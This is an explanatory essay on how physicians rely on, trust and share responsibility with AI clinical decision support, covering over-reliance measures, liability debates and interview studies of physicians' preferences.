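# How physicians share decisions, trust and responsibility with AI decision support

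## Decision support tools and the meaning of trust, reliance and responsibility

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as an alert, a risk score, a marked image or a proposed diagnosis. For example, a radiologist may see no bleeding on a head CT scan of a patient who has fallen, while software flags a suspected hemorrhage on the same images. The radiologist can look again, but if she still disagrees with the software, only one of the two readings can go into the report. Physicians increasingly make decisions using such advice. Researchers in medicine, psychology, law and philosophy study when physicians follow it, which decisions physicians want to keep for themselves, and who is responsible when a shared decision harms a patient.

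Either the radiologist or the software may misread a scan. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (ICH stands for intracranial hemorrhage, bleeding inside the skull) shows a scan, taken after a patient's fall, with a bleed that a radiologist did not report and the software outlined correctly. But such software also flags bleeds that aren't there and misses real ones. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* lists calcium deposits among the causes of false flags and describes missed bleeds just under the top of the skull. A flag is therefore a reason to look at the scan again, and how strong a reason depends on the tool and the scan.

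A radiologist who has just written "no hemorrhage" and then notices an AI program's flag has received a second opinion, though officially the flag may not count as one. The FDA (2025), which regulates medical devices in the US, cleared one such program, Scaida BrainCT-ICH, in November 2025 to help radiologists decide which scans to read first. The program does not remove scans from the queue and is not a diagnostic device, and radiologists who receive a flag "are responsible for viewing full images".

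### The tools and their place in the work

The oldest tools follow rules that people wrote down. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* traces them to the 1970s and describes their traditional design, in which a program matches a patient's characteristics against a computerized store of medical knowledge and presents a recommendation. Prescribing alerts work this way. When a doctor enters a drug, the program compares it with the patient's other drugs and known conditions and shows a warning if it finds a conflict. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated system of this kind for an experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. After a warning, the prescriber could remove the drug or give a reason and prescribe it anyway. The second choice is an override, a recorded decision not to follow the advice.

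Risk predictors estimate how likely something is to happen to a patient. *When performance is not enough* (Roller, Burchardt and colleagues, 2023) describes one from the Charité hospital in Berlin for kidney transplant recipients. The model was trained on past patient records and uses about 300 items, such as laboratory values and medications, to compute a score between 0 and 100 for the risk of a severe infection within 90 days. A dashboard shows the score over time against green, yellow and red bands, along with the items that affected it most. Drugs that suppress the immune system protect the new kidney but make infection more likely, so the physician still has to weigh one danger against the other when deciding what to do.

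Image readers, like the bleed detector, mark a suspicious spot or flag a whole scan. The newest kind of tool is the large language model (LLM), such as the models behind ChatGPT, which is trained on text and answers free-form questions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), adapted GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, for diagnosis. The physician and the model each work through a case, and the model then produces a table of where they agree and differ, with a short critique of each candidate diagnosis. The physician can also question the model, which the other tools don't allow. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues, in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, hold that two physicians who disagree can exchange arguments but a physician and a machine-learning tool cannot. An LLM can at least reply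 to an objection, though it is debatable whether the reply counts as a reason.

Risk predictors, image readers and LLMs that advise clinicians are all based on machine learning. The term "AI adviser" covers these tools when a clinician may accept or reject their proposals.

An AI tool can show its advice before or after the clinician forms a judgment. If the advice is on the screen when she opens the case, it may anchor her, meaning that the first information she sees pulls her later judgment towards it. The alternative is to show the advice only after she has committed to a provisional reading. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with veterinary radiologists, calls these the one-step and two-step workflows, and Everett and colleagues speak of AI as first or second opinion. The two-step workflow protects the clinician's own view, perhaps too well, since people who have committed to an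 answer may defend it.

A prescribing alert appears only when the program detects a problem, so most of the time the clinician sees no advice. The absence of an alert rules out an error only if the program checks for that error and would catch it, but it is easy to assume that any prescription without an alert is safe.

Software can also sort the queue before any clinician sees the case. The cleared bleed detector only changes the order, and a radiologist eventually reads every scan. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a bolder proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol. In one of their models, the AI clears normal results by itself and passes only abnormal ones to the radiologist. No physician decides whether to follow the AI on the scans it clears, because whoever installed the system made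 that decision in advance for all of them.

### Trust and reliance

Most of this research treats trust as an attitude. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* follows Lee and See in defining it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when things are uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Reliance is what clinicians do with the advice, and researchers measure it by checking whether clinicians' decisions follow that advice.

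Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and a physician can show one without the other. A radiologist on a night shift may think the bleed detector is poor but still open its flagged scans first, because forty scans are waiting and she has no better way to order them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) explicitly allows for such reliance without trust. Conversely, a transplant physician may give the infection score top marks on a questionnaire but leave the immune-suppressing drugs unchanged when it turns red, because the patient has already lost one kidney to rejection.

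Some philosophers would object to saying that physicians "trust" software. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* explains that we rely on a bridge but trust a colleague, because only the colleague has made a commitment and can betray us. It attributes to Hatherley the view that software can be reliable but can't be trusted or trustworthy. It also discusses Ferrario and colleagues, who respond with a less demanding definition, in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while monitoring less closely whatever makes it reliable. That is close to what psychologists treat as a hazard.

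Physicians who use decision support risk automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of searching and checking for themselves. Lyell and colleagues distinguish two errors that it produces. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* gives the example of a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who uses an AI system for chest pain. If the system wrongly suggests indigestion and she sends the patient home, she makes an error of commission by acting on bad advice. If the system fails to warn of a heart attack and she therefore never looks for one, she makes an error of omission.

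Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and its rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a clinician follows. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and its rate is the share of correct recommendations that a clinician rejects. Both rates measure only outcomes. Automation bias is one possible explanation for over-reliance, but a clinician can also check everything and still find a wrong recommendation convincing.

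Calibration is the match between confidence, whether in oneself or in a tool, and actual accuracy. If a tool is right about 80 times in 100 and a physician believes this, her confidence in it is calibrated, but she still does not know which recommendations are wrong.

### One hundred cases

Suppose an AI adviser recommends "bleed" or "no bleed" in 100 cases and is right in 80 and wrong in 20. The physician follows 76 of the right recommendations and 12 of the wrong ones, so her agreement rate is 88%. Her under-reliance rate, the share of right recommendations she rejects, is 5% (4 of 80). Her over-reliance rate, the share of wrong recommendations she follows, is 60% (12 of 20).

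The 88% looks reassuring and the 60% does not, yet they describe the same behaviour. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *u* the under-reliance rate and *o* the over-reliance rate, then

agreement = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*o*

which here is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88. Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones four to one, so the agreement rate mostly reflects how she handles good advice. And many pairs of *u* and *o* give the same total. Here are three physicians with identical agreement rates; because the question is yes-or-no, rejecting a wrong recommendation yields the right answer.

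| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Agreement | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A (the example) | 76 | 12 | 88% | 5% | 60% | 84 |
| Physician B | 80 | 8 | 88% | 0% | 40% | 92 |
| Physician C | 68 | 20 | 88% | 15% | 100% | 68 |

The adviser alone would get 80 decisions right. B does much better than that, but C would do better by accepting all the advice. Someone who followed 88% of the advice at random would make about 73 correct decisions.

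Raees and Papangelis stress a second problem, which is that a physician's decision may match the advice without having been influenced by it. To tell whether it was, researchers need her reading from before she saw the recommendation, which only a two-step workflow records. Suppose A's first reading already matched the advice in 70 of the cases where it was right and in 7 where it was wrong, and that she kept her answer in all of these. In the remaining 23 cases she disagreed with the advice. It was right in 10 of them, and she switched to its answer in 6. She was right in the other 13, and she switched in 5. The advice therefore changed 11 decisions, 6 for the better and 5 for the worse, and raised her correct answers from 83 to 84. Her agreement rate of 88% does not show how small this gain was.

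In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use only these disagreements to define the level of reliance. It is the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two differ, here 11 in 23, or 48%. They also object to the usual over-reliance rate because it judges decisions by hindsight. If a physician can do little better than guess on a kind of scan and the adviser is right four times in five, following the adviser is the sensible choice, but the one case in five where it is wrong still counts as over-reliance. Physician C illustrates another oddity they discuss. She does worse than the AI alone, which suggests that she should rely on it more, yet her over-reliance rate is as high as it can be.

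Their remedy is to compare the physician with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. Part of any shortfall then comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and the rest from following it in the wrong cases. This seems right to me in principle, but it requires many cases and a record of physicians' first readings. The simpler rates remain usable as long as nobody treats the over-reliance rate as a measure of carelessness.

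Risk scores need a different measure, since a physician can move part of the way toward a score. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "weight of advice", which measures how far people shift their estimates toward the advice they receive. A physician who first estimates the infection risk at 20, sees a score of 60 and settles on 30 has moved 10 points out of 40, a weight of 0.25. Like agreement, this measures the advice's influence, which may be good or bad.

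### Task responsibility, accountability and liability

If one of A's 12 wrong decisions harms a patient, the question of who is responsible can mean several things. Task responsibility is the duty to carry out part of the work, such as reading the scan first. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and answer for its result to patients, employers or the profession. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) makes similar distinctions and warns that identifying whose duty a task was does not establish that this person is liable or to blame.

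Someone can be responsible for a task, for explaining what happened or for compensating a patient without being responsible in all three ways. The head of a radiology department may have to explain to a family why the detector's alert was switched off that night, although reading the scan was somebody else's task. A radiologist who misses a bleed that a colleague catches an hour later, before it does any damage, still owes her department an explanation, but there is no harm to compensate. A radiologist who does the assigned task with all the care the profession expects, but misses a bleed that hardly anyone would have seen, may owe the injured patient nothing under a law that requires fault.

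*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* lists having caused the harm as a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be vicariously responsible for harm it did not contribute to. The standard case is a hospital that pays for the mistake of a radiologist it employs.

Software complicates responsibility because it can take over a task, such as sorting the queue, but cannot explain itself to a family or pay damages. Ammeling and colleagues start from the usual answer, that the attending physician makes the final decision and is legally responsible for the diagnosis, but point out that the physician did not choose the data behind the tool and often cannot tell how it reached its output. Some writers therefore fear a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but no person seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible.

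### Kinds of evidence

No single method can answer all of these questions. Philosophical and legal argument can be used to work out who ought to answer for a decision, but not to find out how physicians behave. Interviews can uncover reasons and worries that questionnaires miss, but they include too few people to show how common those are. Surveys can estimate this, though only from what physicians report about themselves, and a high trust score is compatible with any of the three rows in the table above. Calculating an over-reliance rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters know this because they choose the cases, often as vignettes, which are written or simulated patients. However, decisions in these experiments cannot harm anyone, and Everett and colleagues call their own vignette results hypothesis-generating because the study lacked real clinical encounters.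 Studies in working clinics include real patients and time pressure, but the correct answer may emerge late or never, and a new tool is often introduced alongside other changes. Experiments with mock jurors show how laypeople assign blame in an invented case, which is quite different from reaching a verdict after a trial with expert witnesses. Laws and professional rules set out who has which duties, but not whether physicians know the rules or act on them.

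## Arguments about who should answer for a shared decision

Philosophers usually hold a person responsible for an outcome only if the person had control over it and knew what they were doing. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), takes this to mean that people must know the relevant facts about their action and be free to choose among suitable alternatives. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, apply a stricter test of knowledge by asking whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the consequences. On this test, ignorance of a drug's danger does not excuse a physician who prescribes it without reading the warning label, because she could easily have known.

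A radiologist who misses a bleed while working alone normally meets both conditions for responsibility, because she decided what to write and knew that a missed bleed can kill. When an AI advises her, perhaps nobody meets both conditions, and some writers fear this "responsibility gap". Others fear that she will be blamed whether or not she meets them.

### The responsibility gap

For ordinary machines, Matthias thinks, the operating manual settles the matter. It tells the operator what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to do that. His argument that learning machines break this arrangement runs roughly as follows:

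1. We can justly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and they lack that control if they cannot predict what it will do.
2. The manufacturer cannot predict what a learning machine will do. Programmers train it on examples instead of writing its rules, nobody can read what it has learned from the numbers inside it, and some systems keep learning after delivery.
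3. The operator cannot predict it either, and often cannot supervise it, because the machine has information that the operator lacks or works too fast to follow.
4. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible itself. (This step is implicit in Matthias; Ammeling and colleagues spell it out.)
5. Therefore some harms occur for which we can justly hold nobody responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for cancer cells in needle biopsies, for use in places such as poor rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its programmers have made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias argues that if a healthy patient gets a cancer diagnosis, it would be unjust to hold the programmers responsible, because they have already done the best they could. A specialist can't check every result either, because a place with a specialist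 would not need the program.

The example does not help Matthias's argument much. The programmers decided which errors to allow, and they could foresee that some healthy patients would get frightening results. Matthias replies in a footnote that a performance statistic is no guarantee against errors and therefore does not help to assign responsibility. But medicine routinely assigns responsibility on the basis of statistics. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in a hundred is responsible for recommending it, even though she cannot say which patient will die. The point about continued learning applies only to some tools. If developers train a model once and then freeze it, a hospital can test the model on its own past patients before anyone relies on it.

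Ammeling and colleagues doubt that the original argument fits diagnosis, where the physician makes the final decision, but they find that both conditions are still harder to meet. An opaque tool makes it hard for her to notice errors and to justify the diagnosis to the patient, which is part of her job. And a careful physician who relied on the tool because a regulator recommended it is not responsible for skewed data that its developers collected. The difficulty is then that many people contributed to the decision and each can blame another.

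### Accepting the risk and sharing it

One reply is that there is no responsibility gap, because the physician knowingly accepts the risk. She knows the tool is sometimes wrong, nobody forces her to use it, and her job as the clinician in charge is to weigh advice from all sources and catch mistakes. Smith and colleagues describe much of this argument in order to reject it. They point out that she cannot easily question a tool as she would a colleague. They add that hospitals buy such tools hoping to find what physicians overlook, so a recommendation that looks wrong to her may be the kind of finding the hospital wanted.

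Smith and colleagues also question how free a physician is to refuse to use an AI tool. In their example, the UK body that advises on treatments endorses a tool, the hospital buys it and expects staff to use it, the physician's insurer expects the same, and the patient asks for it.

Their doubt about whether physicians can spot errors seems too general. A physician often knows things the tool was never given, such as what the patient told her that morning, and can catch mistakes caused by the missing information. She is much less able to catch an error in the calculation itself. Accepting a known risk makes her responsible for choosing to use the tool, but that doesn't make her responsible for every error it makes. If the hospital made that choice for her, the reply is an argument for holding the hospital responsible.

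Smith and colleagues argue that developers should share responsibility with clinicians. In their view, companies that build a tool to influence treatment, and sell it on the claim that it can do what clinicians cannot, have chosen to take part in patient care. These companies therefore owe patients a duty of care much as clinicians do, and are responsible for harm if they breach it. Smith and colleagues expect this to make companies think harder about safety, since at present a company can profit from an imperfect tool while the clinician answers for its errors. They reject the objection that it doesn't matter who is responsible as long as the patient is compensated, usually by the clinician's employer, because a lawsuit harms the clinician professionally and personally even if she pays nothing.

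Hospitals can share responsibility too. *AI liability*, an opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review, argues that developers should answer for the data, the design and their claims about performance. Health systems should answer for testing the tool locally, fitting it into clinical work and training staff, and clinicians for using it appropriately and checking its output in proportion to the risk. Dividing the duties this way removes much of the gap in responsibility, because even though nobody may have controlled the output that harmed the patient, somebody controlled the training data, the local tests and the time available for checking.

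A patient can still come to harm when everyone has done their part. Matthias notes that societies already handle accidents that are nobody's fault by spreading the cost through taxes and insurance. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, describe a proposal for insurance schemes in which clinicians and developers pool the risk. Such schemes would compensate the patient, but the family might still lack an explanation of what happened.

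### Blame for the nearest human

A different worry is that people will find someone to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analyses several high-profile accidents with automated systems and their press coverage, and argues that people can assign responsibility to a human who had limited control over the system. The term comes from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

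Elish's account is compatible with a responsibility gap, because she is concerned with whom people actually blame, while Matthias is concerned with whom we could justly blame. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, the physician whose name is on the report is an obvious person to blame.

Lawton and colleagues call a clinician in this position a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. They describe a tool that recommends starting insulin for a patient with diabetes, which the physician can accept or replace with her own decision. She may not know that the tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its recommendation may make her doubt her own assessment. A two-step workflow helps only if her decision matches the recommendation.

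Besides financial harm, clinicians involved in an error can suffer depression and post-traumatic stress, Lawton and colleagues note. They add that learning from the error is one of the few good things to come out of it. That is hard to do if nobody can explain how the tool went wrong. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at an English hospital trust, lists being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest in the paper.

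Lawton and colleagues would remedy this by changing what the tool shows. Instead of recommending insulin, it could predict blood test results or the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and the physician and patient would decide together. They think clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability for a decision they understood. Smith and colleagues are less hopeful about this kind of design. They argue that a probability from an opaque calculation influences a physician much as a recommendation does, though perhaps less strongly. If the tool underestimates the risk of a heart attack, the physician is no more likely to notice than before. The redesign does give her back the part of the decision that depends on what the patient wants. Lawton and colleagues would deal with defective predictions through a reformed law on faulty products.

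### The superhuman burden

In a 2025 viewpoint in *JAMA Health Forum*, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers, of the University of Texas at Austin and Johns Hopkins, argue that physicians are expected to do something that may be beyond human ability. According to an account of the argument in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), health care organisations are adopting AI faster than lawmakers can regulate it. In the meantime, physicians have to rely on it to reduce errors and also work out when to ignore it. They risk relying on it too much or too little, and an opaque tool gives them little help in avoiding either. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) quotes Patil and colleagues as explaining that the burden falls on physicians because people perceive the human operator as having control over how the technology is used.

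A little arithmetic supports them. Suppose a physician has no way of telling good advice from bad and rejects a share *r* of it at random. Then

under-reliance rate = *r*

over-reliance rate = 1 − *r*

and the two always add up to 1. If she becomes more suspicious, whatever she takes off one rate she adds to the other. With an adviser that is right in 80 cases out of 100, rejecting ten recommendations at random means throwing out eight good ones, on average, to catch two bad ones. Telling her to be more careful will not help. To lower both rates she needs some sign of which recommendations are likely to be wrong, such as her own reading of the case or a note that the tool does badly on scans from a particular machine.

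Few physicians see enough cases to discover alone where a tool fails, but a hospital can collect the data. Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers want health care organisations to track outcomes and tell physicians where the tool works and where it doesn't. Physicians would also get checklists and practise on simulated patients. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* likewise calls for hospitals to build checks into templates and screens instead of leaving each physician to improvise. The outcome data seem the most promising of these proposals, since a checklist takes time and Myers himself complains that AI guidance is already "just one more thing for physicians to consider".

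The word "superhuman" may still be too strong. Physicians have always acted on blood tests and colleagues' reports that are sometimes wrong, and few people would call a physician negligent merely because the laboratory made a mistake. No human could be right about the advice every time, but a physician could fairly be expected to take reasonable steps with the information she has. The argument is therefore strongest against people who judge her by how the case turned out.

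### What stays with the physician

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School argue that physicians should bear a large share of the responsibility. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes their commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can already match or exceed physicians at some tasks, such as diagnosis from written cases. But choosing a treatment also means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and they argue that this choice has no "correct" answer. For example, software may correctly identify a cancer in an 85-year-old woman. The guideline may recommend chemotherapy based on trials in younger people, while she would rather spend the summer at home. Departing from the guideline may be good medicine, and Parsons and Rodman hold that someone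 has to answer for that decision.

Some argue that the clinician should answer for a shared decision, however accurate AI becomes. They think the clinician must reason about the decision and have a stake in how it turns out, not just sign off on it. They also believe that this stake improves the decision. A physician who knows she will answer for the result weighs her options differently, and if she expects to see the patient again, she considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly. The American Medical Association takes a similar position. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports that the association's August 2026 framework keeps physicians ultimately responsible for decisions that fit patients' goals.

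A person can answer for a decision without being the best one to make it. The head of a radiology department, for example, answers for scans she has never seen. Patients may be owed a person who will explain a decision and take responsibility for it, but it doesn't follow that this person should make the decision, or that she would make it better than the software. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), by ethicists at the University of Tübingen, argues that physicians have discretion because it serves patients, so there is a case for limiting it if something else serves them better. The paper concludes that physicians still need discretion because of the present limitations of AI tools, and that a physician may depart from the AI's advice if she has arguments that it is not best for a particular patient. But those limitations are temporary if *Will Autonomous AI Exceed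 AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, whose authors include the investor Vinod Khosla, is right that AI alone will come to outperform physicians who use it.

Parsons and Rodman could reply that people decide better when they have a stake in the outcome, but this is an empirical claim, and a stake can also distort decisions. Bettelheim reports a researcher's concern that physicians who fear a lawsuit will order scans their patients don't need. Their other reply, that treatment depends on the patient's goals, is stronger, because an accurate diagnosis does not settle whether the 85-year-old should have chemotherapy. But those goals belong to the patient, and Lawton and colleagues can imagine an AI system that asks her about them. Parsons and Rodman make a good case that a person must answer to the patient, but their case that the same person must also make the decision depends on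 how well that person makes it.

### Three cases

BMJ Future Health (2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Suppose she overrides the tool and the nodule turns out to be cancer. There is no responsibility gap, because the advice was right and she freely rejected it, knowing it might be right. But she may not deserve blame. If she scanned the nodule again, found the features of a cyst and knew that the tool often flags cysts, her decision was reasonable. If she dismissed the flag without a second look, she was careless. A record of the override alone would be the same in both cases, so she would have to give her reasons to distinguish them, as Parsons and Rodman would require.

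Others may share responsibility even in this case. If the tool constantly flags cysts, its developer and the hospital have given her good reason to discount it. BMJ Future Health also points out that overriding the tool would require her to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify forgoing a biopsy. A hospital that makes rejecting advice this much work is partly responsible for the unnecessary biopsies that result when physicians give in.

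Suppose that a transplant physician uses an infection score like the one at the Charité. The connection to the laboratory has failed, the program fills in the missing results with typical values, and the screen shows a reassuring green score with no warning. She leaves the immune-suppressing drugs unchanged, and the patient develops a severe infection. She had control in a limited sense, because she could have lowered the dose, but a reasonable physician could not have foreseen that the score used typical values in place of missing results. She accepted that the tool would sometimes be wrong, but not that it would produce a score without warning her that data were missing.

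Blaming the physician would make her a liability sink, someone who absorbs blame for faults she didn't control. There is no responsibility gap, however, because the developer decided that the program would produce a score without the results, and the hospital was in charge of the connection. Even Matthias's older rule for candles would cover this case, since a score that conceals missing data is a defect. The physician still owes the patient an explanation, as Parsons and Rodman would insist, but she cannot give one until the hospital finds out what data the program received. The time-stamped records of a tool's actions that Becker's Hospital Review calls for would help here. Her position would be different if the screen had shown the date of the last blood test and she had overlooked it.

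The hardest case for Parsons and Rodman is one in which no physician makes a decision. Suppose a tool sorts the head scans in an emergency department and gives low priority to a patient with a bleed. The radiologist on duty works through the list in order and reaches the scan four hours later, too late to prevent permanent damage. She never accepted or rejected any advice about this patient. By Parsons and Rodman's standard, nobody owned the decision, because nobody reasoned about it. Elish's work suggests that the radiologist will still get the blame.

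The hospital can be responsible in this case even though no expert is available to check the tool, as in the gap that Matthias describes. Somebody at the hospital decided to let the tool set the order and could have limited how long any scan may wait. Suppose tests show that the tool ranks one bleed in 100 near the bottom, and the hospital scans 500 patients with bleeds a year. The hospital can then expect the tool to rank about five of them near the bottom each year, though it cannot predict which ones. If it set no limit on waiting, it is to blame for harm it could foresee and prevent.

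A hospital might test the tool, set a sensible limit and find that radiologists now read most bleeds sooner than when they took scans in order of arrival. Even then, a patient whom the old order would have saved may come to harm within the limit, though nobody is at fault. The hospital chose an arrangement that helped most patients but harmed this one, so it owes the family an explanation and arguably compensation.

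## Interviews on what physicians want to decide themselves

Parsons and Rodman think physicians should keep the decisions that depend on a patient's goals. Interviewed physicians usually want to keep more. They want to make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment, and some would want to even if software could do the whole job. They gladly give up other work, especially paperwork, and many like the idea of a program that checks for anything they have missed.

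### Who talked about which tool

*Many roads lead to Rome* (Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) analyses what physicians at Ghent University Hospital said as they thought aloud while sorting thirty statements about decision support. The statements described what such a system might do, for instance when someone prescribes a drug or orders a scan. The physicians' electronic records offered no decision support at the time, though the hospital had decided to move to a system that would.

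Some interviewers described a real tool that the physicians had not used. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues asked Dutch cardiologists about ARGUS, an algorithm that uses routine health records to rule out disease of the heart's arteries in patients with chest complaints (*Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, 2026). The interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In Liège, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues described FLUTE, a planned platform that would help physicians read prostate MRI scans and avoid unnecessary biopsies (*Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, 2026).

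For *Nothing works without the doctor*, Samhammer, Roller and colleagues (2022) interviewed physicians at the Charité in Berlin who had tried the software in an experiment. The physicians had estimated the risk that a transplanted kidney would be rejected or fail within 90 days, first alone and then with the software's prediction. For *Physicians’ Perspectives on AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Vijayakumar, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed people in Singapore who knew CURATE.AI, a program for choosing drug doses. The physician varies a patient's dose and measures the response, and the program builds a profile from that patient's data alone. It then recommends the next dose and updates the profile as new measurements come in.

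Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, asked staff at one English hospital trust about any AI they had encountered at work, from blood-cell analysers to bed-management dashboards. The most experienced users were German physicians training in general practice. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed them between March and June 2026 about LLMs, mainly ChatGPT and the AI in Amboss, a medical reference service. The physicians mostly used free applications on their own devices.

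| Study | People interviewed | Tool | Experience with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Cauwenberge and colleagues | 24 hospital physicians | Imagined advice in the patient record | None, and little with similar tools |
| Samhammer and colleagues | 14 physicians in kidney transplant care, half of them senior | Risk of rejection or kidney failure | Tested it in an experiment |
| Vijayakumar and colleagues | 12, including 2 medical students | Drug dosing | All knew it, some through its trials |
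| Nouis and colleagues | 40 hospital staff, 6 of them listed as doctors | Various | Direct or indirect |
| Koshmanova and colleagues | 5 radiologists, 4 urologists, 2 radiation oncologists; also 16 patients | Planned aid for reading prostate scans | None, but 7 physicians had used other AI |
| Drogt and colleagues | 9 cardiologists, 2 cardiology fellows; also 20 patients | Ruling out coronary artery disease | None, but all 11 knew other digital tools |
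| Dreher and colleagues | 17 general-practice trainees | LLMs | All used them, 15 at least several times a week |

The interviews covered small groups of people who were willing to talk about AI. Dreher and colleagues contacted 48 trainees and interviewed 17, all of whom had used AI. If 14 of the 17 say that the decision stays with the physician, that doesn't mean about 80% of German trainees think so.

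Physicians also know what a good physician is expected to say, so few would tell a colleague who is recording them that they copy whatever the AI suggests. Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that a wish to give acceptable answers may have affected what physicians told them. A physician who promises to check all the advice may mean it and still not do so at the end of a long shift. To find out whether physicians check the advice, researchers have to include some wrong advice and observe how they respond.

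### What they would hand over

The Ghent physicians were willing to give administrative tasks to a machine but wanted to keep most clinical tasks themselves. One called the administrative work "banal" and would have automated it first. Another most wanted a program to organise patient data by relevance and importance. German trainees already use LLMs to draft certificates and reports, look up doses and compare drugs.

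None of the Ghent physicians gave a clear account of where administration ends, and surgeons placed some tasks outside the core of the job that other physicians placed inside it. The physicians also disagreed about whether psychological and social care was clinical work. One surgeon expected software to take over diagnosis and the choice of therapy but thought automating surgery was "impossible". Another physician was more relaxed about automating jobs she didn't do herself. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues conclude that the division reflects how physicians experience their own work more than what they know about AI. Physicians who are asked what to automate may therefore list the tasks they find tedious.

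Tedious work such as organising patient data can still affect a decision. If a program selects the ten results it ranks as most relevant and leaves out an old scan that shows a kidney abnormality, the physician still chooses the treatment herself, as she wanted, but without knowing about the abnormality.

Calculation is another task physicians might delegate to AI. One of the Singapore interviewees said that patients respond unpredictably to some drugs, and saw making the response more predictable as the main advantage of CURATE.AI. But the physicians wanted to set the highest and lowest permitted doses in advance and have the final say on each recommendation. Limits of 20 and 40 milligrams, for example, would prevent the program from recommending 400, but it could still recommend 40 for a patient who needs 25. Only the physician's judgment or the next measurement would reveal that mistake.

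Six of the 11 Dutch cardiologists and fellows interviewed about ARGUS hoped it would make diagnosis more cost-effective, and five thought it might catch cases that physicians overlook. Ruling out disease also looks like a good routine task to delegate, since most results are negative. But many of those interviewed doubted that a low predicted risk would reassure patients, who might want a scan anyway. If so, the tool would prevent few scans, and cardiologists would have the extra job of explaining to patients why they don't need one.

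Some of the Liège radiologists questioned whether AI had reduced their workload. One said that they still looked at scans in the same way and saved no time. Another complained that if radiologists must supervise everything and remain responsible, "then it's not worth the money". This objection is fair if the tool is meant to save time, but weaker if it is meant to catch missed cancers, because a second reading can be worth paying for even when the first takes as long as before.

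Looking things up with an LLM creates a similar problem. Twelve of the 17 trainees had come across false or contradictory answers, including invented references, and 12 compared answers with guidelines or other standard sources. Nine relied on their own medical knowledge to spot mistakes, and one of them said "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge" to notice that an answer is wrong. A trainee who has forgotten a drug's dose can check the LLM's answer in a reference book in a minute. If she asks for possible causes of a strange set of symptoms, there may be no single page to check, and she can't judge the answer herself because she lacks the same knowledge that she was asking for.

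### What they would share

Many physicians would let an AI adviser take part in diagnosis as long as it acts as a second opinion. Eight of the 11 Dutch cardiologists and fellows said ARGUS could clarify or confirm their own analysis. Fourteen of the German trainees used LLMs for ideas, mostly for diagnoses they hadn't considered, and nine used them to check a judgment they had already formed. One trainee said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

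Physicians in small general practices often have nobody to ask, which makes AI decision support attractive. One trainee said that in a hospital you would call the senior physician. Seven interviewees thought that the breadth of the work and the lack of nearby colleagues made the AI's advice more useful but also more tempting to accept uncritically. Six still preferred to discuss uncertain cases with a colleague or supervisor.

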